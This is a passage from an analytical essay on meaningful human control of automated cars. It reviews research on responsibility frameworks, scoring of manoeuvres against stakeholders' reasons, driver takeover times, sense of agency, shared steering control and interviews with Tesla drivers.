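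A company could also fill in the missing links just by keeping better records. A complete record might show that a named manager left out the camera to save money and knew the possible consequences. Investigators would then know whom to question, but the driver would still have no camera.

### Who can repair what

An audit of this kind does not settle who should make the repairs. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) provides a way to map everyone who can influence an automated system. It draws nine principles from a review of work on weapons, cars and healthcare. Most restate or extend existing ideas, such as tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal influence, but redundancy is new to the theory. Calvert argues that a safety-critical system needs backups, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when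 the user and the machine are both failing.

His procedure has five steps, which are easier to follow with the audited car as an example:

1. List the subsystems and mark each as proximal or distal. The car and its driver are proximal. The manufacturer, driver training, government and society are distal.
2. Examine the proximal controllers. Find out who can operate the car at each moment, whether they are able to, and how they could get better at it.
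3. Examine the distal ones. Find out who can change the design, the training or the rules, whether they could realistically do so, and how they would learn that a change is needed.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the car. Check their knowledge and ability, perhaps through a licence or certificate, and add backups where the chain is weak.
5. Establish whose reasons the car should respond to and where in the design process those reasons enter.

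On this map, the driver and the software share control from moment to moment. The maker controls the design and can change it later through updates. Government sets requirements, and a regulatory authority enforces them. Calvert does not list a road authority separately, but he says the regulatory authority sometimes manages the environment in which the technology operates, which would include decisions about lanes, markings and closures. Society has the most distant influence and usually exerts pressure only after something has gone wrong.

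In the stopped-truck case, only the driver and the software can act within seconds. Within months, the maker can improve the detection of stationary vehicles or add a camera. A road authority can signal that a lane is closed, if it learns of the obstruction in time, and a regulator can make the camera compulsory for the next generation of cars. None of them can easily do another's job, so a regulator who relies on driver vigilance leaves drivers with a task they may be unable to do.

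Calvert also distinguishes two ways in which control can improve. *Explicit distal updating* is a deliberate change from outside, such as new software or a training course. *Implicit proximal updating* is what drivers and learning machines pick up through experience. He expects experienced users to become better at exercising control. But drivers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. A driver whose car has braked for every truck so far, for example, has learned to rely on it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when intelligent steering assistance is on. The maker therefore has to find out what drivers are learning from the car and correct any wrong lessons.

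The framework maps influence but does not determine how much responsibility each party bears. Calvert calls it guidance that people should not follow blindly. He wants users to adapt it by adding the rules and risks of their own field, then check the result with the people involved. In his worked example, hospital doctors review an AI system's diagnoses before treatment, and the system alerts them when its confidence is low. He leaves the technical side of the tracking condition to others. An engineer who has followed all five steps may therefore know that the car should respond to a cyclist's reasons but not know what the car should do when it catches up with the cyclist.

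### Which reasons count on an ordinary road

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The specialists first said which factors should influence how a car plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video about a passenger who has to reach an important meeting on time. Her car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty.

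The researchers divided the answers to the opening questions into single statements, coded them independently, and then settled their disagreements. They assigned each statement to one of four levels: moral norms, trip planning, interaction with other road users, or immediate control of the car. This produced 13 categories of reasons, including safety, regulatory compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and adaptation to local customs.

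In the cyclist case, the specialists treated safety as non-negotiable but were willing to compromise on the law. Only the one specialist with a legal background said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, arguing that a car close behind makes a cyclist uncomfortable, or that a slow car disrupts traffic and frustrates other people. Specialists cited safety for both choices, as one wanted to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another thought holding up traffic was the greater risk.

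This is weak evidence that the car should cross the line. The interviewers asked what would happen next, so those who said what *should* happen were volunteering an opinion, and the rest may have agreed with the lawyer. The interviewees also made different assumptions about the law. One thought overtaking would be legal because British rules allow drivers to pass a cyclist who is going slowly enough. The researchers also recruited professionals through their own networks and referrals, rather than sampling people who cycle on such roads.

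Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the specialists' answers. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience to the law would obstruct comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do what is practical, provided that this is fully safe. Obeying the law remains the default, and departures from it need a justification and limits. The guidelines give no way to weigh the reasons other than safety against each other. The interviewers asked the specialists to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance, but left the analysis of those answers for later.

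### Scoring a manoeuvre

An automated car has to choose a path even when nobody has decided how much weight each reason should get. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues therefore express these reasons as numbers in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025). They simulate a similar scene, based on a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road where passing was illegal. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h, each lane is 3.5 metres wide, and there is no oncoming traffic.

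Three people have a stake in the manoeuvre. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and does not want a car behind him for long. At each moment, a formula gives each person's satisfaction as a number between 0 and 1, and the computer averages these numbers over the whole path. In the general version, each person can have several reasons with weights of their own. With one reason each, the total score of a path is:

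score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The factor B penalizes unequal weights. It is 1 when all three are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0.

The driver's satisfaction stays at 1 until his patience runs out and then falls exponentially. If time is in seconds, his satisfaction five seconds after that point is e^(−0.2 × 5), or about 0.37. The policymaker's satisfaction falls in the same way with the car's distance across the centre line. The cyclist's satisfaction falls both when the car is too near and when it stays near for too long, so a car that remains behind him lowers his satisfaction as well as the driver's.

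When the score of the current path drops below 0.7, the system compares alternatives. In the simulation, equal weights ranked overtaking with a small gap first and staying behind last. Staying behind ranked first when the policymaker's weight dominated, and overtaking with a wide gap ranked first when the cyclist's did. The illustrative scores below reproduce this pattern but leave out B and a fourth option, overtaking with a medium gap. In the last two columns, the person named has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

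| Manoeuvre | Policymaker's score | Driver's score | Cyclist's score | Total, equal weights | Total, policymaker 0.6 | Total, cyclist 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gap overtake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.77** | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Wide-gap overtake | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.68 | **0.72** |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.80** | 0.60 |

For instance, when the policymaker's weight is 0.6, the small-gap overtake scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.78. The situation on the road is the same in the last three columns, but a different option scores highest in each. If the driver and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally, raising the policymaker's weight only from 0.55 to 0.56 switches the car from breaking the law to obeying it.

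The penalty B is meant to stop designers from ignoring anybody, but it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so for a given set of weights it never changes which path wins. If anybody's weight is 0, every path scores 0 and the method cannot choose between them. B can also make the threshold of 0.7 unreachable. When one weight is 0.6 and the others are 0.2, Suryana and colleagues put B at 0.487, although their formula as printed gives about 0.40. With either value, every path would score below 0.7, so a system that kept the same threshold would always be looking for alternatives.

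### The moral choice in the numbers

A score to two decimal places can make a moral decision look like a measurement. Whoever sets the policymaker's weight at 0.55 instead of 0.56 decides that the car will cross a double yellow line, and the passenger and the cyclist will probably never know about this choice. Suryana and colleagues do not say which weights are right or whether they should change with the situation.

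Suryana and colleagues reply that their method makes such choices visible. Any car that catches up with a cyclist has to pass him or stay behind, so its designers have made a trade-off whether or not they wrote it down. Explicit weights let a regulator check whether the car follows the priorities its maker declared, and a cyclists' association could argue for different ones. Suryana and colleagues add that their method exposes the tension between the law and other reasons without endorsing breaking the law.

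This is a good answer for the weights, but the formulas also contain moral choices, which are much harder to notice. The same constant, 0.2, controls how fast every kind of satisfaction falls. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, one metre across the centre line lowers the policymaker's satisfaction as much as one second of lost patience lowers the driver's. A public body would be unlikely to vote for that trade-off.

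The shape of a formula can matter as much as the weights. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing. Suppose the policymaker gives 0 to any path that crosses the line. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake then scores 0.50, the wide one 0.53 and staying behind still 0.67, so the car now obeys the law without any change to the weights.

Adding up scores also conflicts with the specialists' view that safety is non-negotiable, because saving enough time can make up for passing the cyclist too closely. If the cyclist's comfortable distance were two metres, a distance of zero would still score 0.67 on the spatial part of his formula. The planner would presumably have discarded such a path before scoring it, but the score itself would not rule it out. It would be better to exclude every path that fails a minimum safety standard and score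 only the rest. If the small-gap overtake failed that standard, a planner using equal weights would then choose the wide one.

This would also partly answer Kozlovski's objection that there is no common unit for comparing different reasons, because a minimum passing distance doesn't require one. But somebody still has to choose the distance and assign weights to the remaining reasons.

### What can be verified in a learned system

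The scoring method makes reasons explicit, but a planner that has learned to drive from examples may contain nothing that corresponds to the weight a policymaker gives each reason. Suryana and colleagues expect their score to work as an outside check on such planners too, so that regulators could assess a car without seeing its source code. They tested the method on four paths they generated themselves in one simulated scene, so this use remains a proposal.

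A high score shows that a path suits people's reasons, but not that the car chose the path because of them. A learned planner might leave cyclists plenty of room only because most of the roads with cyclists in its training data were wide. On a wide road it would get an excellent score by luck, like the wolf and husky classifier. To test tracking, an examiner has to change one relevant fact at a time. She could narrow the road, add an oncoming car or remove the cyclist, and check that the path changes when it should. She should also change things that ought not to matter, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket in good light, and check that the path stays the same.

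Tests like these support statistical claims about the situations they sample. If a car brakes for all 300 stopped trucks in an independently chosen sample, the examiner can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails to brake for fewer than one in a hundred trucks of that kind. But she has learned very little about trucks parked at an angle if the sample included none.

An examiner can also work backwards from a car's choices to the weights that would explain them, which Suryana and colleagues call inverse interpretability. One choice reveals little about the weights, since a small-gap overtake in the example above is compatible with both equal weights and a policymaker's weight of 0.55. Observing more scenes would narrow the range, or show that no single set of weights fits everything the car does. Either result would be useful to a regulator, but even a perfect fit would describe the car's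 behaviour without showing what goes on inside it.

How well a system's behaviour can be explained depends partly on how engineers built it. Ratti's 2026 paper found an advantage in measurements chosen by experts, and some software for self-driving cars has a similar advantage. It first produces a list of objects ("stationary vehicle, 50 metres ahead") that an examiner can compare with the road. A single network that goes straight from camera images to steering need not produce such a list. The list makes it easier to tell whether the car failed to detect the vehicle or detected it and failed to brake, but it does not explain why the network took one pattern of pixels for a vehicle and another for sky.

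A program's after-the-fact explanation of its own behavior is best treated as a hypothesis. If the explanation is that a car slowed down because of a cyclist, an examiner can rerun the scene in simulation without the cyclist. If the car still slows down, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

Logs provide the scenes for such tests. A useful log records what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, what the car and driver did, and which software version was running. It can show that the car never registered a truck, and investigators can use it with the company's records to find who approved that version. The log alone cannot show what the car would have done if the truck had been a van, but an engineer can alter the recorded scene and replay it. However, if the car takes a different path in the replay, the other road users do not react to the change. After a software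 update, an examiner has to repeat at least the critical tests.

Logs also record only what their designers chose to measure, as with the steering-wheel sensor in Culver City. An engineer can replay a scene repeatedly to test the software, but she can't test the driver this way, because after the first run the driver knows there is a truck in the lane.

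## Experiments on supervising and sharing control

Automation tends to take over the parts of a job that engineers understand best and leave people the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the consequences in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators then have to watch the machinery and step in when it fails, which may be the hardest job in the plant, and they no longer get the practice that would prepare them for it.

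Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the timing and size of corrections. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may therefore control it like a beginner when he takes over, making it swing from one extreme to the other. Because people take over when something has gone wrong, they also need more skill than usual. And they need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but people taking over in an emergency have no time to do so.

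Even monitoring an automated system is hard for people. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also thought that if a computer had been given decisions because human judgement was not good enough, operators could not check those decisions.

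Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to cars. A driver who looks up can see a truck in the lane and know that the software is wrong without following its reasoning. Someone who uses a Level 2 feature only on the motorway still practises driving in town. Her claims about attention apply more directly, and researchers can test them by staging failures.

### Looking at an obstacle and still hitting it

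Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The automation was highly reliable, and nothing went wrong for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as the vehicle ahead of the Tesla in Culver City had revealed the fire truck.

Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but had the wrong expectation and did not understand that they had to act.

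The eye-tracking camera that might have fixed the problem with the supervised car in the earlier audit would have found nothing wrong with these 21 people, which is a serious limitation. The camera is still worth having because it would detect a driver looking at a device in his hand, but it measures where people look, not what they expect the car to do. Victor and colleagues recommend automation that either doesn't rely on the driver or leaves no doubt about the driver's role.

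With 76 drivers, the observed crash rate of 28 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. Even 19 per cent is too high for a regulator to treat attentive drivers as a dependable backup in this situation.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured seeing hazards and acting on them separately. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 regular drivers aged 25 to 63 drove along a city street at 30 mph, by day and after dark, sometimes steering themselves and sometimes supervising a system with their hands off the wheel. On each drive, two pedestrians stepped into the road and an oncoming car turned across it. Three similar events looked dangerous but did not become hazards.

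Eye trackers showed no significant difference in how soon the drivers first looked at the three real hazards. They acted later when they were supervising:

| Hazard | First action when driving manually | First action when supervising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
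| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

People driving manually often slowed down or steered before a pedestrian stepped out, while those supervising the automation more often waited until the danger was real. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres for each second of delay.

Misplaced trust cannot easily explain this delay, because Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. But the researchers had also told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. The delay would probably be shorter for drivers who feel free to brake whenever they like.

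Each drive lasted only about nine minutes, with an event roughly every minute, so the experiment provides little evidence about boredom. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Greenlee and co-workers that lasted 40 minutes and asked drivers to press a button when they noticed a hazard. Supervisors did no worse overall than people driving manually, but their performance declined more over time, and they became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones. This supports Bainbridge's view that attention fades, though the decline was gradual, whereas she described sustaining attention as impossible.

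### How far the car travels in the meantime

*Takeover time* is the time between a warning or a critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 group averages in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

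Much of this range comes from the situations that researchers staged. The group that took almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was less than about eight seconds away or researchers had asked for the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A long takeover time may therefore mean that drivers chose not to hurry. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to distinguish more carefully between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so.

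Comparisons within the same studies are more informative about causes. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, and a request to take over reduced it by 0.58 seconds. People were also one second faster the second time they had to take over. This last result matters for interpreting many other experiments, because an owner whose car fails silently for the first time has had no practice.

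Most of this research is about drivers who receive a warning. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without one. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), who tested augmented-reality displays in a simulator with 48 participants, also observe in *From Awareness to Intent* that researchers have paid much less attention to helping drivers in silent failures, when the automation fails without warning.

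Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, staged a failure in which the car began to drift out of its lane without warning the driver. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off the wheel. All of the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

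To turn such times into distances, multiply them by the car's speed. At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres a second:

| Drivers | Average time to first action | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.14 s | 67 m |
| All studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 85 m |
| Holding a device (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.61 s | 113 m |
| Silent lane drift, hands on (Hussain and colleagues) | 3.7 s | 116 m |
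| Silent lane drift, hands off (Hussain and colleagues) | 8.5 s | 266 m |

The car is still going at full speed at the end of this distance. If it then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 31.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 70 metres to stop.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 70 mph when the vehicle in front moves aside, revealing a stopped truck 3.5 seconds away. The timing is about the same as in Culver City, but at this speed the truck is 110 metres ahead. To stop in time, she would have to brake within about 1.3 seconds. If she took 2.14 seconds, the average in the Level 2 studies, she would hit the truck at about 44 mph. At 2.72 seconds she would hit it at about 56 mph, and at 3.61 seconds she would hit it before she started to brake. She might still avoid the truck by steering into another lane if one were free.

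The two lane-drift times do not belong in this calculation, because a slow drift is harder to notice and less urgent than a truck. They show how long a car can drift uncorrected when nothing draws the driver's attention.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, that collisions are outliers in the distribution, and that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to increase the differences between drivers. If a car gives its driver only the average time to take over, a large minority of drivers will therefore have too little.

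Bainbridge had already considered failures that leave only a few seconds to respond. She thought these required a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. By these standards, improving the emergency brake matters more than improving human supervision when a car may fail to respond to a truck at 70 mph and give no warning.

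### The experience of being in control

Coeckelbergh's worry about passengers who become detached from what their car does is partly a claim about experience. Psychologists study this experience as the sense of agency. They can ask people how far they felt they caused something, or use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*. When a deliberate action has an effect a moment later, people judge the time between the two to be shorter than after a similar involuntary movement. If someone presses a switch and a lamp comes on, the delay seems shorter to her than if a machine had pushed her finger down. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

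Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of whom had expertise in flying. Participants watched a simulated aircraft follow its route, and its heading had to change when another aircraft got in the way. The software always detected the conflict, but four versions of the task divided the remaining work differently. In the first, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the second, the software chose the heading. In the third, it also entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. In the fourth, the participant just watched.

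A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press to report whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participants estimated the delay. The more the software did, the longer their estimates were, and the less they said they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimates did not differ significantly at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs only within a range of delays that depends on the task.

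The first three versions make the most interesting comparison because participants pressed the same button in each, but what they had done beforehand changed how the press felt. The third version closely resembles the job of Horowitz and Scharre's operator with her button and light, and participants felt less agency in it than when they chose the heading themselves.

The fully automatic version is harder to interpret. Participants did not press a button, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound. Waiting may also seem longer to people who have nothing to do. Berberian and colleagues report a strong correlation between the time estimates and the ratings, averaging −0.84, but they calculated it from only four pairs of values per person. If one measure rises at each step and the other falls, a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

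*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* applies these findings to cars. It concludes that automation weakens the causal connection people perceive between an action and its effect, as well as affecting how they rate their own contribution. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* distinguishes systems in which the driver starts or confirms a manoeuvre from those in which the car starts and completes it. These steps are quite like those in the aircraft task. The driver is responsible in both cases, but if Berberian's result carries over, she will feel less involved in the second. George and colleagues cite research in which drivers kept their sense of agency when the automation did what they intended, so the loss may depend on whether the automation departs from the driver's intentions as well as on the amount of automation.

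These experiments do not measure responsibility. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when ordered to act, and those giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. An officer is no less responsible for an order because giving it felt less like his own action. A person can likewise control an automated system from a distance, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, without feeling much agency over what it does.

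A stronger sense of agency does not always mean more control, either. According to *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people feel more agency over an automated object if it responds to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A carmaker could perhaps produce this effect with a light that reacts to the driver's touch. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that a system's reliability can also change how much control operators feel. Berberian and colleagues left for later research whether people with a stronger sense of agency also perform better. Until that is tested, measuring people's sense of agency cannot show whether they are fit to supervise a car.

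### Sharing the steering wheel

Bainbridge argued that automation creates a paradox by giving people a task that only someone still actively in control could do. If she is right, keeping drivers steering may help. George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work.

In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and push against it. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force (0.2 newton metres), the automation stopped steering. It gradually resumed once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

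The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. They drove 1.4 kilometres along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals, and had to overtake slower vehicles in the oncoming lane. After one manual drive, each participant drove four times with each kind of control, in random order. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing. The participants knew that the system might behave unsafely and that they had to intervene if it did.

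With shared control, drivers reacted faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, and needed less peak steering force. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, a smaller difference of 0.35 standard deviations. George and colleagues found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how often drivers reversed the steering.

The difference in reaction time should be treated with some caution because George and colleagues defined the driver's response differently in the two conditions. In shared control, it was the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the car's, and in traded control, the moment when the driver gained authority. They also counted more takeovers in shared control, but in traded control several pushes in quick succession could count as one takeover, because the automation stayed off until the driver had relaxed for a second. The time to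 collision does not have this problem, because they calculated it the same way for both.

After each automated drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues derived most of the statements from the four properties of meaningful human control and predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and what drivers did. They confirmed one of these, that the more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

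However, the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues infer that designers might make drivers feel understood by adjusting the steering forces, without making the car more intelligent. A driver's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence of compatible representations.

Removing the conflict could even be harmful. When the car steered towards the motorcyclist, the driver had to oppose it, and the resistance in the wheel signalled that the car was following a different plan. Much of the conflict may have been unrelated to the failure, since George and colleagues measured it over the whole drive, and people also disagreed with the car about when to overtake. It would make sense for designers to reduce such disagreements while still letting drivers feel what the car is about to do.

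### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with higher ratings for sufficient control. They had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control.

One possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and notice the failure later. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. But that comparison doesn't rule out complacency. Their statistical model already accounted for the kind of control, so the relationship holds among drives of the same kind. People could become complacent within each kind even if shared control makes everyone faster.

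The other explanation they offer is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and a big correction feels more like control. A driver who notices the problem early only has to move the wheel slightly and may hardly feel she has done anything. If this is right, the best supervisors may feel they had the least control, because they react early.

The reversal may also be due to chance, since researchers who test 15 predictions should expect some false positives. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 15, which gives about 0.003. The steering conflict result meets that threshold (p = 0.001), but the reaction time result does not (p = 0.014). Another group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the reversal.

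Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people travelled about six kilometres with and without automation. Those using the automation overestimated how well they understood the situation and how ready they were to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than those driving actively.

*Felt control* is what a driver would report, while *effective control* is the ability to change the outcome in time. A driver can have either without the other. Several of George's participants said that shared control gave them more control, and the safety margins support this, but the drivers at Macquarie thought they were ready when they were not. A manufacturer that asks customers whether they feel in control may therefore learn whether they like the car, but not whether they could avoid a truck. Confusing the two kinds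 of control is dangerous because a driver who feels in control has little reason to watch more closely.

People can also feel responsible without being able to act on that responsibility. George and colleagues found that participants rated their responsibility highly under both kinds of control, with no significant difference between the two. Telling people beforehand that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel that way. In terms of the tracing condition, the driver is then aware of her responsibility but may not have the ability that fair blame requires.

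Their written comments were more varied. One participant felt less responsible when the car forced a manoeuvre on them, and another when they had let go of the wheel in traded control. Low trust made some people feel more responsible, so a carmaker that earns its customers' trust might weaken their sense of responsibility.

George and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The participants were a homogeneous group, and many had little experience of automated cars. The automation was much simpler than a commercial system, and the driver could only steer. A single question cannot cover a concept as complex as responsibility or control, and with 24 people the study could easily miss real relationships. They present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method for evaluating meaningful human control, and state that drivers' perceptions alone cannot show that a system meets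 the conditions for it.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that nobody can die, and George and colleagues think this may have made their participants take more risks and feel safer than they would on a road. Their simulator also didn't move, so drivers couldn't feel the car swerving or accelerating, a sensation that might have alerted them sooner.

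Failures are also far too frequent in most experiments. If a car missed a stopped vehicle once in 50,000 kilometres, someone supervising it at 100 km/h would encounter one such failure in 500 hours, and a study with 24 people would need about 12,000 hours for each of them to encounter one. George and colleagues staged a failure every 1.4 kilometres, so by the third drive their participants had good reason to watch the motorcyclists closely.

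People who expect a failure probably supervise better than people who have almost forgotten that one is possible. Bad results from such experiments are therefore stronger evidence than good ones. When every driver with hands on the wheel corrects the steering in time, this may be partly because people are more alert when they have come to a laboratory for a test. When drivers have had only half an hour of reliable automation and still hit an obstacle they are looking at, they seem unlikely to do better after half a year of it.

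But this is still a guess, because habit could make an owner less careful or more careful. After months with the same car, she might stop watching for trucks altogether. She might also learn that it handles a certain junction badly and put her hands on the wheel whenever she gets there.

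## What users report and whom people blame

A half-hour simulator session cannot show how a driver's habits change over years with the same car, so researchers have also interviewed owners. Owners can describe what they expect from their cars and how closely they watch them, but they are less reliable about what the cars do because they can report only the failures they noticed.

### What Tesla drivers expected and what they got

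In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to 99 of 103 interviews with Tesla drivers in the United States and Canada, leaving out four in German. The drivers used Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also turns at junctions and changes lanes on city streets. Nordhoff had collected the interviews for other research. Nobody had mentioned meaningful human control to the participants, so they could not tailor their answers to the theory, but the questions did not target it.

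To study tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts by computer for passages about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring, and steering that keeps the car in its lane. They judged whether a feature met the manufacturer's expectations by checking if it had behaved as Tesla's website describes, and whether it met the driver's by checking if the driver expressed trust or a feeling of safety.

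Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring met both expectations in more than 80 per cent of the passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. One car braked for somebody its driver had not seen, while another driver had to take over to avoid a piece of wood on the highway. Drivers also complained of *phantom braking*, when a car brakes although nothing is in the way.

Some features worked as Tesla described but still disappointed drivers. One car stayed in its lane but passed parked vehicles too closely for comfort, and another braked for a vehicle turning some 200 metres ahead. No driver in this analysis spoke well of a feature that did not work as Tesla described.

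*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, found, however, that drivers sometimes felt safe even when the car had not done what they wanted. In ordinary braking, accelerating and steering, the car had failed to do what its driver wanted in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could correct the car quickly. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking.

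A driver can therefore feel safe because of their own readiness rather than because of the car, which makes feeling safe a poor substitute for tracking. Some of the classifications are also debatable. One of the 13 passages came from a driver who liked that the car kept its turn signal on for the whole lane change, which hardly seems like a failure to respond to the driver's reasons.

Neither analysis could include failures that nobody noticed. If a car did not detect a stopped truck in the next lane, its driver would have had no reason to mention it in an interview. Tracking also covers how a car would behave in situations its driver had never encountered, which drivers could not report.

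### How closely they followed the rules

Suryana and colleagues examined tracing only for drivers, because Tesla's instructions make them responsible. They took their criteria from those instructions, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to intervene and remain responsible for the car.

| Rule | What drivers mentioned | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Keeping both hands on it | 39 |
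| | Keeping one hand on it | 13 |
| | A difference between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Alertness on highways, often lower | 7 |
| | A difference between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 26 |
| Readiness to intervene | Holding the wheel so as to react quickly | 19 |
| | Keeping a foot ready for the pedals | 10 |
| | A difference between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 28 |
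| Responsibility | Agreeing that the driver is responsible | 19 |

These figures show that many drivers supervised the two systems differently. Drivers generally said that they watched FSD Beta closely and relaxed with Autopilot, especially on highways. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Another rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever a reminder appeared. The figures do not show what share of drivers complied, since one driver can appear in several rows and a driver who gave a short answer may appear in none.

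Most of these people seem to have known the rules, so repeating them would probably achieve little. They adjusted their attention to the danger they perceived. Because the same people used both systems, differences between cautious and careless drivers cannot explain the pattern. FSD Beta may have made more mistakes, or city streets may have demanded more attention. Tesla had also warned users that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

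The interviews probably understate how often drivers stop paying attention. Tesla chose people for the beta programme partly by their safety scores, and the researchers recruited participants mainly through Tesla groups on social media. Members of such groups have reasons to describe their driving favourably when speaking to a stranger on video.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. On tracing, this goes beyond their evidence, because the theory requires only one suitable person among the designers and users, and they did not examine any designers. They do show that the people Tesla assigns responsibility to often don't supervise as its instructions require.

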